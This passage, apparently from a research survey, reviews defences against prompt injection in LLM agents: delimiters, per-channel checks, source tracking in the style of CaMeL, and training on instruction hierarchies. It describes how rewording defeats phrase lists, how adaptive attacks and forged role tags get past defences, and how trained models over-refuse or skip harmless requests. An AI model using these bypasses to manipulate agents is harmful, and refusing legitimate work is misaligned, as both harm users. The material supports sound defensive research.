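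The stricter prompt raised the share of tasks that Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite completed under attack by 42.4 percentage points but lowered it for Gemma-3-12B by 16.9. The averages are also only approximate. Four of the five models were tested with the stricter prompt, delimiters and paraphrasing on only seven of the ten tasks, and GPT-4o-mini classified whether each attack had succeeded. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, it missed 24 of the 60 runs that people had marked as compromised.

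INFUSE varies where an injection appears only within tool results, because all of the attacker's text reached the agent as command output. A reminder after every output therefore covers all the places tested, but a saved memory in the system prompt would have no such reminder next to it.

Even within this channel, results depend on the software around the model. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded and replayed them in Claude Code or Codex, which give the model several structured tools instead of one command line. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of that drop would probably occur in any rerun, because they had picked only successes.

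Developers can also train a defence into the model itself. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. On a set of 400 INFUSE attacks, the larger SecAlign model was compromised 7.8% of the time, compared with 29.6% for ordinary Llama. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta SecAlign against text aimed at an agent's memory, and about half of the injections succeeded. The two tests used different attacks as well as different channels, so the channel alone may not explain the higher success rate.

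### A check at every hand-off

If a defence protects only the place where it acts, a developer can put one in every place. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a team of agents in which a planner divides up the request, workers use tools and memory, and a final model combines their answers. Software checks the user's request, the planner's subtasks, tool results, memories as a worker reads them, the workers' output, and the combined answers.

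Each check compares the text with a list of 20 typical attack phrases. A small model turns every sentence into a vector, $e(s)$, so that sentences with similar meanings have similar vectors. The risk score is the closest match between any sentence in the text and any phrase $b$ on the list $B$:

$\text{risk}(t) = \max_{s \in t,\ b \in B} \cos(e(s), e(b))$

The software blocks text that scores 0.60 or more and shortens text that scores between 0.42 and 0.60 to its first two sentences. A check takes about 5 milliseconds and uses no large language model, though the full system also has Claude Sonnet 4.5 score each surviving worker's output five times.

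The table shows attack success rates without and with ChannelGuard, each based on 30 attempts. An attack counted as successful if a harmless marker word appeared in the final answer.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a tool result | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| In the user's request | 33% → 17% | 80% → 3% | 77% → 10% |
| Reworded to avoid the listed phrases | 67% → 67% | 63% → 60% | 57% → 57% |

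ChannelGuard blocked all 30 attacks in tool results on each of five models, including two Claude models. But without it, four of the models had resisted all 30, and the fifth, Qwen, had followed only two. The tool was also simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how much protection ChannelGuard would add in a real product.

The large improvement was for attacks in the user's request, and it came from a single check. When the researchers removed that check, the attack's success rate on Qwen rose back to 73%, so the later checks gave no useful backup against it. Removing any one of the other checks made no difference on Qwen or Llama.

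ChannelGuard checks text for attacks without identifying who is speaking, so the same text gets the same score on every channel. An attacker therefore gains nothing by moving a sentence to another channel, but can still get through by rewording it. A harmless remark by the user and an injected command would also get the same treatment if they resembled the same phrase.

Some other defences handled rewording better. A classifier based on Claude stopped all the reworded attacks on Qwen and Llama, but 43% of those on GPT-5 still succeeded. The classifier examined only the user's input, so it could not stop attacks that arrived through tools or memory. Hossain and colleagues suggest combining classifiers with checks at later points, but they did not test this.

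The same check also gave different results on different models. In one kind of memory attack, the memory check stopped 20 of 30 attempts on GPT-5, 11 on Qwen and none on Llama. The researchers think this happened because models earlier in the chain worded the text that reached the check differently. None of these attacks succeeded even without ChannelGuard, so Llama's safety here came from the model itself.

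Hossain and colleagues use "borrowed safety" to mean protection that comes from the model or the cloud provider and may disappear when a developer changes either. To detect it, they recorded what stopped each attack first. Of 90 attacks through tools and memory on GPT-5 without ChannelGuard, Microsoft Azure's filter stopped 54 and the model resisted the other 36. Llama, running without any provider's filter, resisted all 90. No attack succeeded on either system, so success rates alone would not have shown this difference.

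### Attackers who respond to the defence

INFUSE and the AgentDojo comparison used the same attacks against every defence, but real attackers can study a defence and adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2026), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks tuned to each one. The defences included spotlighting, repetition of the user's request, several classifiers and Meta SecAlign. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

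Their methods vary, but the principle is to try an attack, measure how close it came to working, and use the result to choose the next one. A fixed test leaves out this feedback. Let $p(a, c)$ be the probability that attack $a$ succeeds through channel $c$ against a certain defence. A test with a fixed set of attacks $A$ on one channel $c_0$ estimates

$\dfrac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} p(a, c_0)$

while an attacker with enough attempts approaches

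$\max_{a,\,c}\ p(a, c)$

The average can be close to zero even if one attack works nearly every time. It can also fall because a defence recognises the attacks in $A$, which developers may well have used to design that defence. The maximum is taken over channels as well as wordings, so a defence that stops every attack through web pages may not lower it if attacks through saved memories still work.

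The low attack success rates in fixed tests are therefore best taken as minimums. The stricter prompt in INFUSE let through 14.3% of attacks that were written without it in mind, and an attacker who knew about the reminders could probably do better. A defence's failure in a fixed test is more conclusive. Spotlighting leaves 53.9% of ordinary attacks in tool descriptions working, which is enough to show that it doesn't protect them, even without testing adaptive attacks.

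### Results for current models

Leading developers publish some of their injection results by channel. The table collects figures from system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for coding with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 from Digital Applied (2026), and those for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder. The GPT-5.6 figures come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

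| Model | Channel and conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | graphical interface, 200 attempts, added safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
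| Claude Fable 5 | coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | user's message, attacks by a trained model | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | emails, web pages, files and tool responses | 3.77% |

Opus 4.6 shows how much the channel can matter for a single model. Attacks often worked in the graphical interface, where the model controls a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, but the same kind of attack never worked in the coding test. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts by about a quarter, but it was still more than half.

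The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time ($1 - 0.822^{10} \approx 0.86$). The actual rate was below 86% even after 200 attempts, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others, and repetition helps mainly in the easier ones. The rate for many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one without knowing how much difficulty varies between situations.

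For GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks in tool output succeeded about 75 times as often as direct attacks by a user. The exact ratio means little because the tests used different attacks, but IH-Benchmark also found that attacks through tools succeeded more often. The kind of tool also seems to matter. According to NeuralTrust, which sells security software, Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness with connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 with function calls.

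Defences have improved quickly. The Decoder reports that in a general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But a model that resists every attack in one test can still be vulnerable to others. For example, when Edelman and colleagues imitated user requests, the attack still worked on Opus 5.

None of the rates in the table is specific to tool descriptions, saved memories or messages from other agents. A company considering Opus 5 with long-term memory would learn little from the browser result about attacks through that memory, because a model can resist instructions in one channel and follow them in another. GPT-5.4, for example, resisted Sakib and colleagues' instructions in tool results but not in tool descriptions.

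### Tracking sources in ordinary software

Delimiters, reminders and stricter prompts work only if the model uses the information they add. The software running the agent already records which tool returned each piece of text, and it can use this to limit what the agent does. The best-known system that does this is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

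Suppose a reader asks the library's assistant to find out when the reading room closes on Saturday and email the time to a friend, whose address the reader supplies. In CaMeL, a planning model sees this request but not the web page with the opening hours. It writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts the closing time and emails it to the friend. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and fills in the time.

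An interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the plan step by step, keeps a record of where each value came from and who may see it. If a step combines several values, the result keeps all their sources:

$\text{src}(f(x_1, \dots, x_n)) = \text{src}(x_1) \cup \dots \cup \text{src}(x_n)$

Before every tool call, the interpreter checks this record against a security policy. For email, the policy might require that the recipient's address come from the user. It might also stop the assistant from sending a private file's contents to anyone who isn't already allowed to read it.

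Suppose the page contains an instruction to email the staff list to a stranger. The planning model never receives it, so the instruction can't add a step to the program. The second model might try to follow it, but can only return a value for the closing time. The main attraction of this approach is that the set of actions stays the same however poorly either model tracks who is speaking and however the attacker words the instruction.

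The page can still give the wrong closing time, and CaMeL would send it. An injected line in an article can also distort a summary of it. CaMeL does better when a false value has to go into a sensitive part of an action. If a stranger's email gives a new address for the magazine supplier, CaMeL records the email as the source of the address, however genuine it looks, and a policy can require the librarian's approval before an order goes there. Fei and colleagues showed that a system needs this kind of information from outside the text to catch a well-made false notice.

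CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without its protection. It also used nearly three times as many tokens in a typical task. Someone has to write its policies, and if these are too strict, users will get so many approval requests that they may stop reading them.

CaMeL's design doesn't suit some tasks. If a librarian tells the assistant to do whatever is on a colleague's to-do list, the planning model can't write the program in advance, because the steps are in a document it isn't allowed to read. An ordinary agent would open the list and follow it. To do the same, CaMeL would have to let outside text influence the plan, which it is designed to prevent.

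The guarantee also has limits that depend on the channel. The planning model needs descriptions of the tools, so a malicious description could reach it directly. A saved memory would also reach it directly if the software presented the memory as part of the user's request. Progent, the permission system that Fei and colleagues tested, failed in a similar way when a conversation summary replaced the user's latest message.

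Adding such controls to an existing agent can be difficult. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to their command-line agents and tried them on five models. They replaced CaMeL's interpreter and separate reading model with a program that derived a fixed policy from the user's task and checked each command against it.

The CaMeL-style control changed attack success by between −3.5 and +4.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Progent's only clear effect on attacks was to raise their success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%. It also sharply reduced useful work in three of the four models measured, for example from 54% to 17% in GPT-4o-mini.

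These results apply to the adaptations, not to the original systems, which work with structured tools. An email tool has a separate field for the recipient, so a policy can check where the address came from. On a command line, the same basic operation, such as editing a file, may serve either the user or the attacker. A policy that lets an agent edit a project's configuration file for the user may therefore also allow an injected change to that file.

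## Training on conflicting instructions and how far it transfers

Controls such as CaMeL limit what an agent can do without changing the model. Training can change how the model itself handles conflicts. The basic method is to show it inputs in which two sources disagree and reward answers that follow the higher-ranking one. In the library example, the developer's instructions call for English, but the fetched page contains an instruction to reply in Spanish. The model is rewarded for giving the closing time in English but not in Spanish.

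Developers train models on conflicting instructions in three main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce a correct answer that someone has prepared. In preference training, it gets a good and a bad answer to the same input and learns to favour the good one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model scores them.

All of these methods base the reward on the model's answer, not on how the model arrived at it. If the injected instruction comes last in every training input, a model that always ignores the last instruction gets the same reward as one that ignores instructions from web pages. The two models behave differently only on inputs absent from training, such as a conversation that ends with a real request from the user, so how far the training transfers depends on which rule the model learned.

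### Markers, preference pairs and a separate role

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the recipe, divides the input into a prompt, which contains the developer's instructions, and data, which the model should only process. Software separates the two with reserved tokens that ordinary text can't produce. It also deletes imitations of these tokens from the data, and repeats this until none remain, because removing one imitation can join the text around it into another.

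The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on ordinary instruction data. They left half the examples unchanged, along with any others that had no data part. In the rest, the data ended with an instruction borrowed from another example, sometimes after a fake answer to the original request. The correct answer always ignored the borrowed instruction. After this training, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, compared with up to 96% before, and the quality of ordinary answers barely changed. Attacks optimised by computer against Llama still worked 58% of the time, down from 97%.

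*SecAlign* (2024) uses preference pairs instead of a single correct answer. For example, a user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe and the rejected one is a history of yoga. Training minimises

$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$

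Here $x$ is the input, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ gives an answer's probability under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the original model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the training penalises drifting from the original model. The loss falls as the recipe gains probability relative to the history of yoga, so training pushes the model away from answering the attacker as well as towards answering the user.

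This had a drawback that earlier tests had missed. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to larger models and tested them as agents. It gave untrusted text its own role, "input", alongside the system and user roles. When every injected instruction in the training data came at the end, Llama-3.3-70B completed 15.5% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 59.8% before training. In one task, the user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and it returned an empty reply. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction in the prompt, which in this case was the user's request.

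Meta SecAlign instead puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data, which raised the share of completed tasks to 84.5%. The gain also depended on using the model's own answers as training answers. When the researchers used answers from an older OpenAI model, the share was again 15.5%. The rise above the original 59.8% was also specific to this version of Llama. Three other models stayed within about two points of where they had started.

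Attack success rates alone would have made the worse model look better, because a model can resist every attack by doing nothing. No AgentDojo attacks succeeded against the version that ignored last instructions, compared with 1.9% against the better one.

Two further tests suggest that Meta SecAlign learned more than a rule about position. The researchers scattered injected instructions through the middle of news articles, where they had never appeared during training. The original Llama followed them in 52.9% of the articles and Meta SecAlign in none. The researchers also asked both models to reword commands without carrying them out, which requires treating a command as text to work on. Meta SecAlign did this correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original.

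In Chen and colleagues' security tests, the untrusted text arrived under the same input role as in training. The results show transfer to new tasks and positions, but transfer to a new role was not tested. The method relies on the software to identify and label untrusted text, so it doesn't cover a saved memory that the software loads into the system prompt.

### Harmless questions that trained models skip

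The tendency to ignore late instructions also appears outside agent tasks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models trained with StruQ or SecAlign to answer two unrelated exam questions, neither of which contained an attack. The table shows how often the models gave no usable answer to questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

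| Model and training | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |

The Mistral results are better evidence about position because both questions were in the same user message. With Llama, the second question was in the input role, where the model had been trained not to follow instructions. Skipping that question is close to what the defence was meant to do, even though the system message asked for both answers.

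The researchers counted any reply without a recognisable answer as a refusal, so the refusal figures include replies that were cut short or badly formatted. Their main figures for the original models came from single questions, so a direct comparison with those models is uncertain. A follow-up with five questions per prompt avoids this problem. In it, the original Mistral answered at a steady rate, but the StruQ version's answer rate fell sharply from the second question onwards.

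Li and colleagues also tested whether words common in attacks set off a defence. They took 113 harmless prompts, each containing three such words, and had models judge whether each prompt was an injection. The effects were largest in separate classifiers. LakeraGuard flagged 58.5% of these prompts, compared with 9.1% of ordinary harmless ones, and ProtectAIv2 flagged 53.9%, compared with 13.8%. The words explain only part of these gaps, because the two classifiers still flagged 47.7% and 23.8% of the same prompts without them.

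The fine-tuned models reacted much less. The StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama flagged 12.4% and 15.9% of the prompts with trigger words, compared with 7.1% for the original model. The SecAlign version of Mistral flagged none.

Accuracy on three reasoning tests also fell. Llama's average dropped from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. The researchers attribute this to topics that the training data didn't cover. But they didn't compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the training may have made the models worse at reasoning overall.

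### A controlled test of role learning

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that the usual security tests can't distinguish a model that recognises roles from one that has memorised attacks, because attacks appear only in low-ranking text in both training and testing.

The researchers first showed the problem in GPT-3.5, which they fine-tuned on data modelled on OpenAI's original work on the instruction hierarchy. In their test, the system message told the assistant to refuse certain requests, such as requests for a finance assistant to recommend particular investments. They then added a sentence lifting the restriction, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message. Only the person who writes the system message has the right to lift the restriction.

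The original GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%, so the training had made the model less sensitive to the source. A system message that imposes a rule and then lifts it is contradictory, so the correct refusal rate for the system-message version may not be zero, but a model that respected roles should have treated the two cases differently.

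To study role learning by itself, the researchers then built a simpler setting with two roles, in which all system text is instruction and all user text is data. The training set has about 2,300 examples built from 50 system instructions, and none contains an attack. A model could read the user's text either as material for the task or as a request. In one example, the system message asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user's text asks what would happen if humans could live forever. The correct reply is "Hypothetical".

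The test consists of attacks. The system message sets up a password check, and the user tries to extract the system prompt or gain access without the password. Most of the attacks come from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick a model. The training set contains no attacks, so good results can't come from memorising them.

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B resisted the attacks, first without training and then after three versions of it.

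| Attacks | Original model | First training set | Swapped examples added | First set with shifted positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

### Type of task and distance from the start

The first training set made a large difference, but the model still failed on some surprisingly easy attacks. In one, the user asked for a grammar check, and the model did that instead of checking the password. System messages had set similar tasks in training, and the model seemed to treat a familiar kind of task as an instruction, whoever asked for it.

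Wang and colleagues tested whether a model used roles by swapping the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples. If it did, its answers should have changed, because the instruction and the data had switched roles. The answers stayed largely the same. The researchers then added swapped examples to the training set, with correct answers that ignored the user's text. This raised resistance to the Tensor Trust extraction attacks from 33% to 96%.

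The improved model had a second shortcut. Real system prompts often begin with general remarks, such as telling the model that it is an AI assistant. Putting such remarks before the password task sharply reduced the model's resistance to attacks, while putting them after the task had a much smaller effect. The model appeared to give special authority to the very beginning of the input and to treat everything after it, including the task itself, as no more important than the user's text.

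The added sentences could have confused the model in some other way, so the researchers looked for a change that affected only distance. They used an attack meant to make the model begin its reply with a particular word, and measured the probability of that word. In one experiment, they inserted meaningless blank tokens before the task. In another, they left the text alone and changed only the position numbers, which a model uses to locate each token in the sequence. In both, the model gradually stopped treating the task as an instruction as the task moved further from the start. The second experiment is particularly convincing because the words and tags were identical throughout.

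This resembles the position effect Ye and colleagues found in gpt-oss-20b. Wang and colleagues suspect that models recognise the first tokens well because of their original training on ordinary text, which contains very few role tags. They could also reduce this shortcut by adding suitable examples, but they expect any training set to leave other shortcuts.

### Shifting the position numbers

Their alternative is to make the boundary between the roles easier to detect. If the system message ends at position $k$, the software gives each token $t$ the position number

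$p(t) = t$ for $t \le k$, and $p(t) = t + d$ for $t > k$

With a gap $d$ of 512, a user's message that would have started at position 9 starts at 521. The order within each message stays the same, so the model can still read it normally. A user can't create or remove the gap by typing, because the software assigns the numbers. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to use it. (Other methods add a signal for the role to every token.)

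On the first training set, the gap nearly doubled Llama's resistance to extraction attacks, from 33% to 62%, but barely helped against hijacking. Adding swapped examples worked much better against both. The gap was more useful against the second shortcut. When the researchers combined it with the swapped examples and put general remarks before the task, Llama and Gemma models resisted every set of attacks better than models with ordinary fine-tuning. They also did better than models trained on extra examples that contained such remarks. Llama's accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96% to 97% with the gap and 98% without it.

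Changing the tokens that mark a message's header was less effective. When the researchers also trained these tokens' vectors, Llama's resistance to extraction rose only from 33% to 35%.

The experiment has only one boundary, between a system message and a user message. The source changes many times in an agent's conversation, and a gap shows that the speaker has changed but not who the new speaker is. The researchers also deliberately left out cases in which a user gives legitimate instructions, because a failure there could mean either that the model misread the role or that it missed the conflict.

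### Attacks generated during training

OpenAI's IH-Challenge, the training set that Guo and colleagues describe, extends the same method to a more capable model and several pairs of roles. Each task has a higher-ranking message, an empty slot for a lower-ranking one, and a short program that grades the reply. The higher-ranking message might require valid JSON (a structured text format) or forbid revealing a PIN. Some tasks combine up to six such rules.

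The programs check only the higher-ranking rule, so no text in the slot can change what counts as correct. Language models were less reliable judges. In one example, the system message required a lower-case label and the developer message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly wrote "positive", but a judge model scored the attack as successful.

During training, another model with no safety restrictions fills the slot. It gets a limited number of tries to write a message that makes the current version of the trained model fail, and it can revise the message after seeing the grader's result for each try. The trained model then answers the final version several times, and reinforcement learning makes the successful answers more likely. As the trained model improves, the attacks that still work on it become harder.

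The training set also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model earns no reward for refusing them. When Guo and colleagues left these examples out, average resistance to conflicting instructions rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, partly because the model refused more. Its score for answering permitted requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

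Training on all the examples raised GPT-5-mini's average over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid human testers to attack the models and refine their attempts as they went. The testers beat the original model in 36.2% of their assigned tasks and the trained one in 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The trained model did modestly worse in ordinary chat, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%.

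### Which boundaries improved

The average hides large differences between pairs of roles. The first three rows below come from OpenAI's internal tests, which use long conversations collected from human attacks on earlier models. The last two rows involve tool results.

| Test | GPT-5-mini | After IH-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
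| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Scores rose by 11 and 12 points on the two pairs in which the user ranked lower, but didn't improve on the system–developer pair. That pair started at about the same level as the others, so it had room to rise. If the training had strengthened a general ability to compare ranks, it should have helped there too. But the scores come from different conversations, and the remaining conflicts between system and developer messages may have been harder to judge.

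The roles used in training would help explain this pattern. In the four training examples that Guo and colleagues print, the higher-ranking instruction is in a system message three times and a developer message once, and the slot for the attack is always in a user message. A separate example of a judging error has the attack in a developer message, so training may have included some such conflicts. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether any training attacks were in tool results.

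This uncertainty affects what the jump from 0.44 to 1.00 shows. If the training never put an attack in a tool result, the jump would be strong evidence of transfer from user messages to tools. Even then, the model might not have become better at judging which source has authority. The test uses a fixed set of attacks that try to make an agent do harmful things, such as sending malicious emails, so a model that had become better at recognising manipulation in any channel would also do well. The score on CyberSecEval 2, which mixes conflicts between roles with injections in tool output, rose by only three points, though it had less room to improve.

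GPT-5-mini is also an imperfect starting point for such a test, because OpenAI has been training models on an instruction hierarchy that includes tools since 2024. Training on IH-Challenge may therefore have reinforced something the model had already learned about tool results.

### Training without a tool role

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, come closer to a clean test, because their training data contains only system and user messages. They took 7,192 tasks with rules that a program can check, such as the number of highlighted sections in an answer. For half of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the user's request to conflict with the system message. Claude checked 500 of the rewritten requests and judged that about 88% did conflict.

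The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train open models that reason before they answer. They also added a prompt instructing the model to consider how the system and user messages relate and to give the system message precedence. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results on conflicts from IHEval. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Qwen3-8B | Tool conflicts | Multi-turn conflicts | All conflicts |
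|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 4.4% | 29.8% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning | 26.6% | 28.6% | 34.8% |
| Added prompt | 33.3% | 40.6% | 46.5% |
| Training | 38.7% | 84.5% | 63.5% |

On tool conflicts, the score rose by 34.3 points, with 22.2 from reasoning, 6.7 from the prompt and 5.4 from training. About five sixths of the improvement came before any training. The model scored between 72% and 84% when the tool output didn't conflict with the request, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't explain the low scores on conflicts.

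Training helped far more with conflicts in multi-turn conversations, adding 43.9 points. The training data contained only single exchanges, so this is good evidence of transfer to longer conversations. But those conversations used the same system and user roles as the training data. Transfer was much weaker when the lower-ranking instruction came from a role that was missing from the training data.

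Some of the 5.4 points may have nothing to do with ranking sources. In another version of the experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of tasks without any conflicts. Its score on all conflicts still rose from 46.5% to 54.0%, nearly half of the gain from the full training, probably because the model had become better at following instructions in general. They don't give a separate figure for tool conflicts in this version, so it's unclear how much of the tool gain came from learning to rank sources.

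The added prompt mentions only the system and the user, yet it improved the score on tool conflicts by more than the training did. Thinking about which instruction should prevail may help a model notice conflicts the prompt doesn't mention. In a larger and newer model, Qwen3.6-35B, the prompt raised the score on all conflicts from 71.1% to 91.0%, and training added only another 1.5 points. That model could already apply a ranking when asked, like the models in *Control Illusion* that improved once the prompt stated the ranking.

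### One notion of authority or several boundaries

These results are more consistent with separate improvements at several boundaries than with a single learned notion of authority. Training helped most when the test used the same roles as the training data, and otherwise helped little or not at all. The exception is OpenAI's internal injection test, where it is unclear which roles the training included and why performance improved.

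Some of what models learn may still transfer across boundaries. A general habit of looking for conflicts would explain the modest gains on tools, but it wouldn't be enough for a model to judge how much authority a tool result has. Comparisons between finished models don't settle whether learning transfers. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), IH-Benchmark's results for 37 model variants show that strong compliance with the system over the user does not predict resistance to conflicts in tool output. The strong correlation across 32 configurations seems to suggest the opposite.

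An experiment that left out one channel at a time would give a much clearer answer. Researchers would train one copy of a model on conflicts in user messages, tool results, retrieved documents and messages from other agents. A second copy would get the same training without, for instance, any conflicts in tool results. A third would do the same tasks with no conflicts at all, to measure how much comes from better instruction following. For a channel $c$, the share of the benefit that transfers is

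$T_c = \dfrac{S_{\text{without } c} - S_{\text{no conflicts}}}{S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{no conflicts}}}$

Each $S$ is that copy's score on conflicts in channel $c$. Suppose the copy trained without conflicts resists 40% of instructions in tool results and the copy trained on conflicts in every channel resists 90%. If the copy that never trained on tool conflicts resists 85%, $T_c$ is 0.9, and nearly all of the protection carries over. If it resists 45%, $T_c$ is 0.1, and the model has mostly learned each boundary separately.

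The prompt should state the full ranking of channels for every copy, so that the model can know the rank of the omitted channel. The test instructions should use new wording and include harmless requests, such as a change of language, because a model might resist dangerous ones just by recognising them. In some cases, the user should tell the model to follow a document, to check whether the model has learned to ignore everything outside the user's message.

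Released models have often already been trained on tool injections, so an early version without that training would be a better starting point. It would also help to repeat the experiment on several models, because the same training might teach one model a new ranking and only strengthen an existing one in another. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) sorted eight models by how they handled conflicts between system and user messages. Some favoured the system message, others leaned towards the user message, and in a third group the channel made no difference.

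Published work contains parts of this experiment. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) trains Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B on three sets of conflicts and tests the models on system-over-user, system-over-tool and user-over-tool conflicts. One training set has conflicts between two goals, another has conflicts involving constraints, and the third combines them. This design can show which kinds of conflict are most useful in training, but it does not compare channels.

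Zheng and colleagues did not include a tool role in their training. Without a copy of Qwen3-8B that was also trained on tool conflicts, we can't tell whether the 5.4 points are most of what such training could achieve or only a small part.

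## Marking the source on every token

A role tag appears once, before text that may run to thousands of tokens, so the model has to carry the tag's effect forward to every token. Training and shifted position numbers can help, but neither labels each token with its source.

Another approach is to mark every token with its source. A model first converts each token to a vector, called its embedding, using a table learned during training. The word "reply" has the same embedding in a librarian's request as in a stranger's email. The software has a record of where each token came from, so it can change the vector according to the source. An attacker can choose the words on a web page but can't write this mark, because the software adds it after the text has become numbers.

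### Tags that outsiders can copy

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, give two reasons for marking every token instead of using tags. Only a few tokens in a tagged prompt carry information about the source, so the signal probably weakens over a long document. An attacker may also discover the special tokens used as tags and copy them.

Typing a copy of a role tag doesn't work on hosted services that clean up outside text, but it can work on applications built on open models. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) examines cases where the typed copy turns into the real tag. With some models, telling the system to treat the user's message as data stopped ordinary injected commands but not forged tags. Removing the typed name that produces the reserved token stopped the forged tags.

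*LTBD* (2026) trains only four vectors, one for each of the tokens that open and close the trusted instructions and the untrusted data, and leaves the model itself unchanged. These tokens still mark only the boundaries, so the model has to carry their effect across the text in between.

The theoretical paper *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a source mark could provide a real separation if users couldn't write it, every layer preserved it and attention couldn't change it. The paper cites ASIDE, which rotates the embeddings of data, as an early example. But ASIDE applies its mark only once, before the first layer, and nothing in its design prevents later layers from weakening it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the mark survives.

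### The same word as an instruction and as data

Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) learns one vector for each source and adds it to the embedding of every token from that source:

$x_m = E_{\text{token}}[t_m] + E_{\text{source}}[s_m]$

Here $t_m$ is the token at position $m$ and $s_m$ is its source.

ASIDE, which Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) describe in *ASIDE*, leaves the embeddings of instructions alone and rotates those of data by 90 degrees. It takes the numbers in each embedding in pairs:

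$(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4, \dots) \mapsto (-x_2, x_1, -x_4, x_3, \dots)$

Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, supply the mark again at every layer. If $x_{ij}$ is the vector for token $i$ at layer $j$, and $k_i$ is the token's level of privilege, their method (AIR) uses

$x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + S_j[k_i]$

where $S_j$ is a table of learned vectors for that layer.

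Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and the embedding for "reply" is $(3, 1)$. In this example, ISE has learned the vector $(0, 0)$ for instructions and $(1, -2)$ for data.

| Method | "Reply" as an instruction | "Reply" as data |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| ISE | (3, 1) | (4, −1) |
| ASIDE | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |

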